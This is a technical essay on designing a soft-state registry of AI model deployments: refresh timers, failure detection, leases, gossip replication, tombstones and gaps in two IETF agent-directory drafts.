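T(m + ps)/R + qhR.

The first term falls as R grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest where they are equal, which gives

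best R = √( T(m + ps) / (qh) ).

This fits what Lui and colleagues write about their formula. The best interval grows with the length of the session, and the loss probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator, since q equals p with explicit removal. It also fits their account of when designers choose hard state, which is when refreshes use a lot of resources or accidentally losing an entry does a lot of harm. Both conditions make the best interval longer.

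Suppose a deployment runs for 100 days (2,400 hours) on a network that loses 5% of messages. The penalty is 1 unit for each refresh, 20 for setting an entry up again, and 300 for each hour an entry is stale. These values are invented, but they reflect the idea that a stale safety entry is much worse than an extra message. In pure soft state, the best refresh interval is √(2,400 × 2 / 300) = 4 hours.

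| Refresh interval | Refreshes | Setting up again | Stale entry | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 2,400 | 2,400 | 300 | 5,100 |
| 4 hours | 600 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 8 hours | 300 | 300 | 2,400 | 3,000 |
| 16 hours | 150 | 150 | 4,800 | 5,100 |

An operator can choose the interval using rough estimates of the costs, because doubling it from 4 to 8 hours raises the total cost by only a quarter. If the registry keeps an entry until three announcements in a row are missed, stale entries last about three times as long, and the best interval drops to about 1.6 hours.

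Explicit removal makes a much bigger difference. Lowering q from 1 to 0.05 raises the best interval to about 18 hours and reduces the total cost from 2,400 to about 540, so pure soft state is clearly the worse choice with these numbers.

When the operator's server fails and can't send a removal message, the design with the 18-hour interval leaves a stale entry in place for about 18 hours, and its total cost rises from 540 to about 5,600. Pure soft state with the 4-hour interval still has a total cost of 2,400 because it never relied on the removal message.

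### When conditions are worse than expected

Lui and colleagues make the same point more generally. If designers know the network conditions, they can always configure a hard-state protocol that outperforms its soft-state counterpart. But as conditions become worse than they assumed, the hard-state protocol deteriorates much faster.

In one example, attackers reserve places on a server and leave without releasing them. The server has 32 places, more than enough for its ordinary visitors. With a long, hard-state timer, attackers who made up only 10% of the traffic caused the server to reject close to 30% of requests. With a timer a hundred times shorter, the server coped even when attackers made up 30% of the traffic. A registry that accepts entries from anyone would face a similar problem with fake entries that nobody removes.

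Another example is closer to what a suspension might look like. A server sends video over a link that can carry only three sessions without loss, and viewers send their stop messages over the same link. When the link gets crowded, it loses these messages, so the server keeps sending video to people who have left, which crowds the link further. In the soft-state version, each viewer regularly signals that it is still watching, and the server stops sending to a viewer when that viewer's signals stop. This works even on a bad link because the server can stop without receiving a message.

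The three researchers chose the numbers in these mathematical models themselves, and the models don't show how often such conditions occur. Their soft-state designs also did slightly worse in quiet conditions. But AI operators would have good reason to fear a failure like the one in the video example. An operator that disconnects its systems after a break-in may have to suspend its models while it can't tell anyone.

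### Two directories for AI agents

*Agent Registration and Discovery Protocol (ARDP)* (Pioli, 2026) and *Agent Directory* (Jimenez, 2026) both propose soft state for directories of AI agents. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF, and the IETF hasn't endorsed either one. Internet-Drafts are themselves a kind of soft state, since they expire after six months unless renewed. Pioli's February 2026 version expires on 28 August, and Jimenez's May version expires on 9 November.

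| | ARDP | Agent Directory |
|---|---|---|
| Default lifetime | 300 seconds, in an example configuration | 24 hours |
| Shortest lifetime | 30 seconds, in the same example | 60 seconds |
| Longest lifetime | 1 hour, in the same example | 7 days recommended |
| When to refresh | By half the lifetime, with a random shift | Any time before expiry |
| How to refresh | Send the registration again, with a fresh signature | Send an empty request, or new contents |
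| Early removal | The agent may deregister | The agent may delete its registration |

In both drafts the agent sends a web request and gets a response, so it can tell whether a refresh succeeded and retry at once if it didn't. Ji and colleagues call this approach soft state with reliable updates. With a lifetime of 300 seconds, an agent that refreshes after 150 seconds or less has at least 150 seconds to repeat a failed attempt. Without the random shift, a thousand agents that restarted together after a power cut would keep contacting the directory in the same second.

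The default lifetime is five minutes for Pioli and a day for Jimenez. Pioli expects agents that may be short-lived and move between machines, so an address could be wrong within minutes. Jimenez adapted an existing directory for small connected devices such as sensors. By default, an agent that crashes just after registering there stays listed for a day. That is tolerable for an address, because a client that calls a dead agent gets no answer and looks for another. B gets no such signal if A has switched off a safeguard such as a classifier, because B's calls to the model go through exactly as before.

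Neither draft has a field for the underlying model, its risk classification, its safeguards or a suspension. An ARDP registration contains the agent's identifier, network addresses, protocols and lifetime. Its presence field has only three values, "online", "offline" and "degraded". In the Agent Directory, an agent can also list its version, vendor and capabilities, but "capability" there means a function the agent offers, such as summarising a document, not an ability that might be dangerous.

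The Agent Directory's empty refresh is convenient for an address, because the agent's presence there confirms it. In a model entry, an empty refresh would have to leave the evidence date unchanged, because it adds no new evidence about the model's capabilities or safety.

### Minutes, days and months

The fields of a model entry go out of date at very different speeds. If they all share one timer, either the author repeats the operator's legal name every few minutes or readers wait days for news of a suspension. It would be better to split each entry into three parts under one identifier and give each part its own sequence number, signature and lifetime.

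| Part | Fields | Announced every | Lifetime | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Suspension state, access group, hash of the safeguard settings | 10 minutes | 65 minutes | 5.5 minutes |
| Assessment | Risk classification, description of the safeguards, data terms | Day | 6.5 days | 13 hours |
| Background | Operator's legal name, hash of the weights, finished test results | 30 days | 195 days | 17 days |

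In each row, the entry expires after six missed announcements. If each announcement independently had a 5% chance of being lost, the status entries for all 1,200 pairs together would have about one false expiry a year, and the other entries almost none.

The status part needs the shortest timer because software reads it before calling a model, and because an old value can do harm immediately. It expires after 65 minutes so that it won't outlast a long outage. An operator that has heard nothing from A for an hour shouldn't keep assuming that A's model has all its safeguards, however it interprets the silence. The risk classification can have a longer timer because it changes only a few times a year, and its readers are mostly people making decisions over days. A finished test result never changes, so repeating it monthly is enough. But an operator that joins the registry shouldn't have to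 wait a month to receive it, so newcomers need a way to request a full copy.

The traffic is negligible for a company running AI models. Sending the status of 40 entries to 30 operators every ten minutes takes two messages a second in total. At 1,000 bytes each, that is 16,000 bits per second, four times SAP's old default limit. Authors should still randomly vary when they send messages, as SAP and ARDP do, so that they don't arrive in bursts.

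The schedule limits how long a mistake can last, but it is too slow for urgent news. An author that suspends a model, removes a safeguard or restricts access should announce the new status at once and repeat it after one, two, four and eight minutes before returning to the normal schedule. If losses are independent, the chance that a receiver misses all five messages is about one in three million. If the link is down, the receiver will miss them all, and the old status will expire within 65 minutes of the last announcement that arrived. The author can also ask receivers to confirm an urgent message, as long as it doesn't wait for their replies before acting.

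Under this procedure, Anthropic would have announced on 12 June that Fable 5 was suspended. It would have had to keep the entry, because the deployment still existed, and repeat the announcement every ten minutes until the model returned, more than 2,500 times in all.

A withdrawal message is for a deployment that has ended permanently. It needs the next sequence number and the author's signature. Without the signature, anyone could delete a rival's entry. Handley and colleagues included a similar rule in SAP: listeners should ignore a deletion that lacks valid authentication. The receiver also has to keep a record of the withdrawal for a while, in case a delayed copy of the old entry arrives later.

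## What a missing or expired entry means

When B dropped A's entry at 15:30, A's model was still running, and only the server that sent the announcements had failed. B wants to know whether the model still runs with the safeguards listed in the entry, but the expiry showed only that no new announcement had reached B within the entry's lifetime. At least five different events could have caused the same expiry.

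| What happened | Is the model still running? | Are the recorded safeguards still in place? |
|---|---|---|
| A's announcement server broke down | Yes | Yes |
| The link between A and B failed | Yes | Probably, but B would miss any change |
| A retired the model and the withdrawal message got lost | No | No longer matters |
| A left the registry | Probably | Unknown |
| A removed a safeguard and stopped announcing to hide it | Yes | No |

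B receives nothing in all five cases, so it cannot use silence alone to tell them apart. If B assumes the model is off, it is right only about the retired model. If B assumes nothing has changed, it is right about the broken server and usually about the broken link, but badly wrong about the hidden change.

### Completeness and accuracy

A failure detector is a program that guesses from missing messages whether another computer has stopped. In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) describe these programs by two properties, completeness and accuracy. Strong completeness means that every working computer eventually suspects every crashed one and never stops suspecting it. Strong accuracy means that no computer is suspected before it crashes.

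A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by always suspecting everything, or accuracy alone by never suspecting anything, but it would be useless either way.

If messages can take any length of time, a crashed operator looks the same as a slow one, so a timeout can't catch every crash without the risk of suspecting an operator that is still running. Any timeout may turn out too short, and waiting forever would mean never suspecting an operator that has crashed.

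Chandra and Toueg therefore also define a weaker form of accuracy, in which false suspicions only have to stop eventually. B can achieve this by lengthening its timeout for A after each false suspicion. This works if delays have some upper limit, even an unknown one, because enough mistakes would push the timeout past that limit, and B would then make no more. Without a limit, the mistakes may go on forever. No detector can always prevent this. If one could, a group with a majority of working participants could use it to finish every vote, which Fischer and colleagues proved impossible.

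A registry could lengthen the lifetime of an operator's entries after each false expiry. That lifetime would need a cap, because otherwise the operators that announce least reliably would have the entries that stay stale longest.

Completeness is easier to improve, because only one working participant needs to notice a crash. In Chandra and Toueg's procedure, participants regularly send each other their lists of suspects. When B gets a list from C, it adds C's suspects to its own list and removes C, because C has evidently just sent a message.

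Even a perfect failure detector would only tell B whether A's announcement server had crashed. It wouldn't tell B whether A's classifier was on.

### Asking others first

B can at least find out whether the problem lies between itself and A. *SWIM* (Das, Gupta and Motivala, 2002) describes a system in which each computer regularly picks another at random and sends it a short test message. If it gets no reply in time, it asks several others to test the same computer and pass on any answer. The extra messages take different routes, so they may avoid a congested link.

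Suppose the network loses 5% of messages, each independently of the others. A direct test needs two messages to get through, so it fails 9.75% of the time. A test through a helper needs four, so it fails 18.5% of the time. The direct test and three helper tests all fail about once in 1,600 attempts.

In a registry, operator B could ask three other operators whether they had heard from operator A. If one of them had a newer announcement, it could forward the announcement to B, who could check A's signature without having to trust the operator that sent it. But if an operator said it had heard nothing, B couldn't verify that, and a rival might say so falsely.

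SWIM also has a waiting stage. When a computer fails its tests, the group first marks it as "suspected" and tells the other members. If it responds before a deadline, the group clears it. Otherwise, the group declares it failed. Das and colleagues accept slower detection in return for fewer false alarms.

The group also needs a way to tell a new suspicion from an old one. The lecture slides *Suspicion Mechanism* explain that in SWIM, each computer has a counter that only it can raise. A suspicion overrides an "alive" message with the same counter value, but the suspected computer can clear itself by sending an "alive" message with a higher value. A registry can use its sequence numbers in the same way, so A's announcement 11 would clear a suspicion that B attached to number 10.

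In SWIM, a message that a member has failed overrides every other message about that member. A registry shouldn't copy this rule, because an operator may return with the same deployment after a long outage. Only a withdrawal signed by the operator itself should be final.

Sometimes an entry expires because of a fault on the observer's side. Das and colleagues warn that a slow computer that loses many incoming messages may wrongly report several healthy ones as failed. *Lifeguard* (2017) reports that this remained a problem in Consul, a widely used program that tracks which services are running on a network, even with SWIM's waiting stage. Before B attributes an expired entry to someone else's failure, it should check its other entries. If all 40 expired within the same few minutes, the most likely cause is B's own connection.

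### A level of suspicion

Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, replace the choice between "trust" and "suspect" with a number that rises as the silence continues. The receiver stores the times of recent arrivals, fits a normal (bell-shaped) curve to the gaps between them, and calculates the probability P that a gap would last longer than the current one. The suspicion level is

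φ = −log₁₀ P.

The level is 1 when a tenth of normal gaps would last longer, 2 for a hundredth and 3 for a thousandth.

Each reader can then choose its own threshold, or several. In one of Hayashibara and colleagues' examples, a computer that assigns jobs to others stops sending new jobs to a silent computer at a low level of suspicion, reassigns its unfinished jobs at a moderate level, and removes it from the list at a high level. Facebook based failure detection in its Cassandra database on this method because an alternative was too slow, according to Phan-Ba's *A literature review of failure detection* (2015).

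Hayashibara and colleagues tested the detector for a week on messages sent from Switzerland to Japan about ten times a second. The network lost only 0.4% of nearly six million messages, but the losses tended to come in runs, the longest lasting about two minutes. Single lost messages caused false suspicions until the threshold reached somewhere between 8 and 12. In theory, a threshold of 8 should produce about one false suspicion per 100 million messages, but the network lost one or more messages in a row 814 times that week.

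The problem probably comes from assuming that delays follow a bell curve. A bell curve fits ordinary delays well enough, but it makes a gap as long as the one left by a lost message nearly impossible. A registry would do better to count how often gaps of each length have occurred, though collecting enough data can be slow. Most of the tests used a record of 1,000 arrivals, which takes a week to collect at one announcement every ten minutes and nearly three years at one a day.

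Hayashibara and colleagues describe a threshold of 3 as having about a 0.1% chance of a mistake. This means that about one gap in a thousand lasts long enough to reach that threshold while the sender is working normally, not that 99.9% of alarms are real. An entry announced every ten minutes has 52,560 gaps a year, so it would cause about 53 false alarms a year. If A goes silent once in five years, only about one alarm in 260 is real.

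### How many expiries are real

The same calculation works for an ordinary timer. With hourly announcements, a lifetime of three and a half hours and independent losses of 5%, each copy of an entry falsely expires about 1.04 times a year. Suppose that once in five years, or 0.2 times a year, the deployment really ends or loses its safeguards and A sends nothing more. The share of expiries that are real is then

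0.2 / (0.2 + 1.04) = 0.16, or 16%.

B can improve on this by waiting. If A is still announcing, each further announcement has a 5% chance of getting lost, so waiting for each one rules out 95% of the remaining false expiries. The fourth announcement is due half an hour after the expiry.

But waiting doesn't help when the announcement server is broken, because no announcements arrive, just as when a deployment has stopped. The last column adds one long breakdown of A's server per year, during which the model runs normally.

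| Announcements missed in a row | Real, if only lost messages cause false expiries | Real, with one server breakdown a year as well |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the entry expires) | 16% | 9% |
| 4 | 79% | 16% |
| 5 | 99% | 17% |

The last column never rises above 17%, however long B waits. To exceed that, B needs evidence from outside the registry, such as A's website or a phone call.

The figures also hold only if losses are independent. If half of all losses are followed by another, at the same overall loss rate, each copy falsely expires about 55 times a year and fewer than one expiry in 250 is real. An operator should count its own false expiries before deciding how to respond to an expiry.

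### When to act on an expiry

Let q be the share of expiries that are real. Acting on a false expiry costs F, and ignoring a real one costs M. If B always acts, it loses (1 − q)F per expiry on average, and if it never acts, it loses qM. It should act when

qM > (1 − q)F, or M/F > (1 − q)/q.

When q is 16%, the ratio on the right is about 5.2, so B should act if ignoring a real expiry would do more than 5.2 times as much harm as reacting to a false one. The ratio rises to about 10 if the server breaks down once a year, and to about 270 if losses come in runs. It falls to about 0.26 if only independent losses cause false expiries and A has missed a fourth announcement.

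Suppose D uses A's model to answer its customers' questions, and switching to another model for half an hour costs $200 in extra work and worse answers. At a ratio of 5.2, D should switch if carrying on after a real stop would cost more than $1,040. Redirecting only cybersecurity questions might cost $10, and would be worth doing if it prevented a loss of more than $52. D can therefore take cheap precautions as soon as an entry expires and wait for more evidence before taking expensive ones.

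### When a permission expires

D can weigh these consequences only if it may keep using the model after the entry expires. It could not do so if the entry were a lease, which *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines as a contract that gives its holder certain rights for a limited time. Gray and Cheriton designed leases for computers that keep copies of files from a central server. A computer may use its copy without asking the server until its lease expires, perhaps after ten seconds. It must then renew the lease before using the copy again.

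The holder of an expired permission has to stop, while expired information leaves its reader knowing less but changes nobody's rights. Chandra and Toueg describe a similar difference between failure detectors. In their approach, a suspicion is only a hint, and the suspected participant keeps all its rights, so a mistake may cause delay but not a wrong result. Isis, a toolkit for programs that run on several computers, instead forced out any participant that its detector suspected, even one that was working. It therefore had to set its timeouts near the worst case, while a detector that only gives hints can set them near the average.

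A law could turn registry entries into leases. McKernon and colleagues' rule that third parties may use only registered models would have this effect if it required the entry to be current. When a cloud provider's copy of the entry for A's model expired, either the provider would have to stop offering the model or customers would have to stop calling it.

A false expiry would cause an outage. The 1,250 false expiries a year in the earlier example would add up to about 690 hours of interruption, or only about 35 minutes for each of the 1,200 copies. But if A's announcement server broke down for an afternoon, all A's customers would have to stop using a working model. An attacker who couldn't break into the model could shut it down by attacking that server. A scheme like this would need long lifetimes, early renewals that the receiver confirms, and more than one announcement server.

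Gray and Cheriton's leases also restrict the server that grants them. While a lease lasts, the server may not change the file without the holder's approval. If the server can't reach the holder, it has to wait for the lease to expire.

A registry could use this idea without any law. A could promise not to weaken a safeguard until every copy of the old status has expired. If each status lasted 65 minutes and A announced at 10:00 that it would withdraw a classifier, it would leave the classifier on until shortly after 11:05. By then D would have received the news or dropped the old status, even if the link was down. A could still suspend a model at once, since relying on a safeguard is harmless when the model is off. The promise would not help if the classifier failed.

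The promise also depends on D counting the lifetime from when A sent the announcement, because a delayed message would otherwise extend it. Gray and Cheriton point out that a holder with a slow clock may keep using an expired lease, so A should wait a little longer than the lifetime to allow for clock errors.

### Certificates and internet addresses

Web browsers and the internet's address system both need rules for when they can't get current information, and in recent years those rules have changed in opposite directions.

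A website's certificate lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. If somebody steals the site's secret key, the organisation that issued the certificate can revoke it. For years, browsers that checked for revocation asked the issuer's server whether a certificate was still good, and most accepted the certificate if they got no answer. If they had rejected it, a breakdown at one issuer could have blocked a huge number of working sites. But an attacker who can send a victim to a fake site can often block the browser's request to the issuer too, so the check was likely to fail during an attack.

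Short-lived certificates reduce the problem, because an attacker can't stop a certificate from expiring by blocking a message. Since 15 March 2026, industry rules have limited new public certificates to 200 days, down from 398, and the limit will fall to 47 days in March 2029. In August 2025, Let's Encrypt, a large non-profit issuer, shut down a service that browsers used to check whether its certificates had been revoked, and it now also offers certificates that last about six days.

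The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Computers called resolvers store the answers for a period that the name's owner sets. Gray and Cheriton classed these stored answers as hints, since the owner may change an address before the period ends. Resolvers traditionally discarded an answer once it expired. RFC 8767, a 2020 IETF standard, lets them keep using it if they can't reach the owner's servers, for instance during an attack. Resolvers should still try to get a fresh answer first, and the standard suggests using expired answers for no more than one to three days.

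An old address usually still works. If it doesn't, the connection normally fails, or the certificate check shows that the browser has reached the wrong site. An old certificate for a stolen key gives no such warning, because the fake site looks exactly like the real one.

The status part of a registry entry is more like the certificate, because a missing classifier gives D no warning either. Software therefore shouldn't treat an expired status as current. The background part is more like an address, so a reader may keep using an old test result if the registry shows its date and marks it as expired.

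### Four states to record

If a registry deletes expired entries, operators can't tell a model whose announcements got lost from one that nobody ever registered. Each operator's copy should instead distinguish four states.

| State | What the receiver has | How software should treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Never announced | No entry from the author for this deployment | As unknown; ask other operators for a copy |
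| Expired | The last entry, its number and the time of the last announcement | As out of date; apply the reader's own rule for silence |
| Withdrawn | The author's signed message that the deployment has ended for good | As ended; reject older copies |
| Suspended | A current signed entry that marks the deployment as switched off for now | As unavailable; keep listening for changes |

Only the author, A, can mark a deployment "withdrawn" or "suspended". Receivers infer "expired" and "never announced" from the messages that have reached them, so receiver B may correctly list an entry as expired while receiver C correctly lists it as current. If B passes on what it knows, it should write "last heard from A at 12:00" rather than "A has stopped". Similarly, "never announced" means only that B has no record of an announcement, since A may have announced the deployment before B joined the registry.

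A suspension's entry can also expire before the suspension ends. Suppose Anthropic had announced Fable 5's suspension every ten minutes from 12 June and its announcement server had failed on the 20th. Every copy of the status would have expired within 65 minutes. The registry should then have recorded the status as "expired, last known state suspended". Software that deleted the entry and put no restrictions on unlisted models would have treated the suspension as over, although the government's order was still in force.

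## How entries travel between operators

So far, operator A has sent its announcements directly to every other operator. It could instead send them to a central register, to one of several linked registers, or to whichever operators it can reach, which then pass them on. The choice matters most when someone wants to stop an entry from spreading, or when the organisation that should pass it on stops working.

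### Four arrangements

With a central register, authors send their entries to one body, and readers get one complete list from it, so nobody has to reconcile different copies. But the body, or any government with power over it, can keep an entry out. If the US Commerce Department had run such a register in June, it could have left out Fable 5's suspension, because its letter to Anthropic was confidential. Readers would have had to learn of the suspension from Anthropic's website.

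In a federation, each operator sends entries to a home register, and the registers copy from one another. An American and a Chinese register could exchange entries without either joining the other. A home register can still withhold its members' entries, and other registers can decline to import them.

A distributed hash table divides the list among the participants. Software gives each participant a long number and hashes each entry's identifier into a number of the same kind. Each entry is stored by the few participants whose numbers are closest to its own. To find an entry, a reader asks any participant it knows, and that participant refers the reader to others whose numbers are closer to the entry's. Each step roughly halves the number of candidates, so a search among 50 participants takes about six steps at most.

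Hash tables suit networks with millions of participants, none of which could store the whole list. Even 2,000 entries in a registry of models, at 3,000 bytes each, come to only six megabytes, so every operator can keep a full copy. A hash table would also leave A's safety record with a few operators picked by the hash, who may be A's rivals. An attacker could join under many numbers until several landed next to A's entry, and then deny that the entry exists. Muscariello, Pandey and Polic (2025), in *The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service*, describe a directory of AI agents that uses a hash table. They list a related attack, a flood of fake index announcements, and leave part of the defence to future work.

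Gossip needs no register at all. Each operator regularly contacts another one at random, and the two exchange news, including news about third parties.

| Arrangement | Who can block an entry | What delays it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central register | The body that runs it, or a government with power over that body | An outage at the register | The register loses data and has no backup |
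| Federated registers | The author's home register; any other register, for its own readers | Slow copying between registers | The home register fails before passing it on |
| Distributed hash table | The few participants that store it | Search steps that time out | Those participants all leave at once |
| Gossip | Nobody, once the author has reached one participant that passes it on | Bad luck in the choice of partners | Every holder fails before passing it on |

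### Gossip at Xerox

Much of the theory of gossip comes from work on a company directory at Xerox. In the 1980s, the directory ran on several hundred servers, which translated names into machine addresses on a network that stretched from Japan to Europe. *Epidemic Algorithms for Replicated Database Maintenance* (Demers, Gealy and colleagues, 1989; first presented in 1987) describes the problems the directory ran into.

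A server that changed a record mailed the change to all the others. Some mail got lost, and a server's list of the other servers was sometimes incomplete. So each night, every server was also supposed to compare its records with those of another server, a procedure called anti-entropy. When the records differed, the software mailed the correct value to every site again. For one part of the directory, stored at 300 sites, this could add 90,000 messages in a night. The network couldn't carry them, and mail, file transfer and name lookup broke down.

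Demers and colleagues switched off the remailing and studied how well random exchanges could do the job. When B contacts C, they can settle their differences in three ways:

- Push: B gives C anything that B has in a newer version.
- Pull: B takes from C anything that C has in a newer version.
- Push-pull: they do both.

Suppose only operator A knows of a change, and in each round every operator that knows of it pushes it to one other operator at random. At first almost every message reaches an operator that hasn't heard, so the number of informed operators roughly doubles each round. With n operators, this phase takes about log₂ n rounds. Towards the end, most messages go to operators that already know. An uninformed operator then has a chance of about 1/e, or 37%, of receiving no message in a given round, so reaching the last few takes roughly another ln n rounds.

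The total for n operators is log₂ n + ln n rounds, plus a small constant. According to *Randomized Rumor Spreading Revisited (Long Version)* (2023), Frieze and Grimmett first proved the main part of this estimate and Pittel sharpened it. For the average number of rounds, *Asymptotics for Pull on the Complete Graph* (2021) puts the constant at about 1.18. With 50 operators, the average is 5.6 + 3.9 + 1.2, or about 10.7 rounds. At one round a minute, news of a suspension would take about 11 minutes to reach the last operator.

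Operators can speed this up by contacting several others per round. *Optimal epidemic dissemination* (2017) gives the estimate for k contacts each as log₍ₖ₊₁₎ n + (ln n)/k plus a constant. For 50 operators, increasing k from one to three reduces the sum of the two main terms from 9.6 rounds to 4.1.

Pull works much better when only a few operators have missed the news, which is the usual situation after a direct announcement. Let p be the share of operators that haven't heard. With pull, an operator stays uninformed only if it asks another uninformed one, so p becomes p² after one round. With push, p falls only to about p/e. If an announcement missed 5 operators out of 50, Demers and colleagues' formulas give these averages:

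| | Uninformed at the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 5 | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| Pull | 5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |

To avoid comparing nearly identical tables in full, two servers can first compare checksums, which are short codes computed from each table's contents. They compare the tables themselves only if the checksums differ. But recent changes have usually reached some servers and not others, so the checksums differ most of the time. Demers and colleagues therefore have the servers exchange recent changes first and then compare checksums. The period counted as recent must be at least as long as a change takes to reach every server. Otherwise the checksums usually still differ, and the servers send slightly more data than they would without them.

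A registry would have this problem constantly, because status announcements raise a sequence number every ten minutes. Two operators could exchange all their status parts, which are small, and compare hashes only for the assessment and background parts, which change less often.

Demers and colleagues also studied a method called rumour mongering, which uses fewer resources. A server passes on a new change until it has contacted too many others that already have it, then stops. A few servers may never receive the change, so the system still needs anti-entropy as a backup.

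### Fifty operators can message each other directly

If each of 50 operators sends its current entries to the other 49, the group sends 50 × 49 = 2,450 messages per cycle. With a ten-minute cycle, that is about four messages a second. If each message is 10,000 bytes, the group sends only 24.5 megabytes per cycle.

The next table compares this with push gossip in which every operator contacts one other per round until the news has reached everybody.

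| Operators | Direct messages per cycle | Average gossip rounds | Gossip messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2,450 | 10.7 | About 540 |
| 300 | 89,700 | 15.1 | About 4,500 |
| 5,000 | 24,995,000 | 22.0 | About 110,000 |

Gossip appears to save traffic even with 50 operators, but each message has to contain everything new the sender has heard, so the number of bytes may not fall. Gossip is clearly worse for a single urgent update because informed operators keep telling others who already know. Reaching all 50 takes more than 200 messages on average, compared with 49 sent directly. Gossip does save traffic with thousands of participants. Xerox had 1980s phone lines and a number of servers between these two scales.

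An earlier Xerox system, Grapevine, used direct mail alone and left its administrators to find and repair the failures. According to Demers and colleagues, this was adequate for a few tens of servers. A registry with 50 operators on several continents shouldn't depend on manual repair, because no administrator has authority over all the operators.

At this scale, gossip adds a way around broken links. Suppose a faulty firewall blocks every message from A to D, while both can still reach the other 48 operators. A's direct announcements to D will fail until somebody repairs the firewall. But if D also pulls from one random operator in each cycle, it will usually get A's latest entry within about ten minutes, because 48 of its 49 possible partners can supply it. Pulling doesn't help if D's own connection has failed. If every operator makes one pull per cycle, the requests and replies add 100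 messages to the 2,450. Pulling also helps a new operator, which needs to know only one existing member to obtain the whole table.

It is therefore sensible for 50 operators to announce entries to each other directly and use pull-based anti-entropy as a backup. A standards body or a government could join as another participant and publish its copy for everyone else, but it could not stop the operators from exchanging entries with each other.

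### Relays that restart the timer

Relaying introduces an error that direct announcements don't have. Suppose A announces a status at 09:00 with a lifetime of 65 minutes. A removes the classifier at 09:05, but its announcement server fails before it can report the removal.

| Time | What happens | When the new copy expires |
|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | B receives the entry from A | 10:05 |
| 10:04 | B passes it to C, which starts a new 65-minute timer | 11:09 |
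| 11:08 | C passes it to D, which starts a new 65-minute timer | 12:13 |

D relies on the missing classifier for more than an hour after receiving the entry, and is still relying on it more than three hours after A removed it. In general, if every relay restarts the full lifetime, an entry that passes through h relays can survive for almost h + 1 lifetimes. Here h is 2, so the limit is three times 65 minutes, which runs out at 12:15.

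The problem can get worse if B deletes its copy at 10:05 and later receives the same entry back from C. B may treat it as new, and the two operators could then keep passing it back and forth forever. An operator can prevent this loop by remembering the entry's last sequence number after it expires, which lets it recognise an announcement that has already expired. This doesn't protect D, which has never seen the entry.

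A can fix this by writing the expiry time itself, 10:05, into the signed entry. Every operator then drops the entry at 10:05, however many relays it has passed through. No relay can postpone the expiry without invalidating the signature.

Relays could also pass on the time remaining before an entry expires. The internet's Domain Name System does this. If a resolver has stored an answer for 40 of the 60 minutes it is valid, it passes the answer on with 20 minutes left. Operators' clocks wouldn't need to agree, but time spent in transit wouldn't be counted. Operators would also have to trust every relay to subtract correctly, so a signed expiry time is safer among rivals.

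A fixed expiry time does depend on clocks. If every operator keeps its clock within 30 seconds of the true time, two clocks can differ by up to a minute. D should therefore stop relying on the entry at 10:04 by its own clock, which loses one minute out of 65. Receivers should also reject any entry whose expiry time is further ahead than the longest lifetime the registry allows. Otherwise they would accept entries that last an extra year from an author whose clock was a year fast.

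### Two federation clauses

The two drafts for agent directories described earlier both allow directories to share entries, and both leave room for this error.

In the Agent Directory draft, Jimenez doesn't specify how directories should exchange entries, but expects that "federated entries carry the original lifetime" and expire if the exchanges stop. The draft defines a lifetime as a number of seconds, and its list of what a registration contains has no start or end time. A second directory that received only these fields couldn't work out how much of the lifetime was left. Sending the original end time would solve this, and "original lifetime" could mean that.

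Suppose an agent registers with the default lifetime of 24 hours and crashes at once. If a second directory copies the entry just before it expires and restarts the timer, and a third does the same with the second's copy, the crashed agent stays listed for almost three days. With the recommended maximum lifetime of seven days, it could stay listed for almost three weeks. Jimenez argues that expiry limits how stale a shared entry can get. This is true if directories share the end time. If they restart the timer, the limit grows with each copy, and there may be no limit when directories copy from each other.

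Pioli comes closer to a solution in ARDP. The server that accepts a registration decides when it expires and should return this time in a field called "expires_at". The federation clause tells caches to "honor remote TTL", but the fields it requires in a response from another server cover only the record's origin and a signature. A careful programmer would use the expiry time, but another might start a new timer when the record arrives and still claim to have followed the clause.

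The consequences would be smaller than in the Agent Directory, because ARDP's example default is 300 seconds. One relay would extend that to ten minutes at most. Pioli could close the gap by requiring "expires_at" in every federated response and having the original server's signature cover it. Jimenez would also need to add an end time to the record.

### Deleting a tombstone too early

Gossip spreads entries well, but it can't spread the absence of an entry. If B has deleted an entry that D still has, comparing their copies gives the same result as if D had received a new entry that B had missed. Demers and colleagues point out that a deleted item needs a placeholder until every site has learned of the deletion. This placeholder is called a tombstone, or a "death certificate" in the Xerox work.

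Suppose operator A retires a deployment on 1 March. Its last ordinary announcement was number 40, and the withdrawal is number 41. Every operator except D stores number 41 as a tombstone, a record that the deployment was withdrawn. D's server is down until 10 April and still has number 40. To save space, the others delete their tombstones after 30 days, on 31 March. When D returns and compares tables with B, B no longer has a record of the withdrawal, so it accepts number 40. After about 11 more rounds of push gossip, every operator may list the retired deployment again.

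If the tombstone had still been there, B would have kept number 41, and D would have corrected its own copy.

An expiry time set by the author prevents most of the damage. The status part of number 40 expired on 1 March, so B would reject it in April. But the background part lasts 195 days in the schedule proposed earlier, so it could come back and stay until September. The deployment would then appear to readers as lapsed rather than withdrawn. To prevent this, a tombstone has to outlast the longest-lived copy of any part of the entry, here 195 days plus an allowance for clock error. If relays restarted the timers, copies could outlast even that.

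A directory whose entries never expire has no such limit on how long it must keep tombstones, because an old copy of a deleted entry might turn up years later. As a compromise, most servers can delete a tombstone after a while and a few can keep a dormant copy. If a server with a dormant copy receives the old entry, the tombstone becomes active and spreads again. A registry of models hardly needs this. A thousand withdrawals a year at 500 bytes each add only half a megabyte a year, so operators can keep every tombstone forever.

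If directories shared entries, the Agent Directory would need tombstones, which are records that an entry was deleted. After an agent deletes its registration, a request for it returns "not found". But another directory could still hold a copy, and the draft's deletion procedure would not stop the first directory from importing it again.

### Cards, registries and indexes for AI agents

Registries of AI agents already use several of these arrangements. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five such registries.

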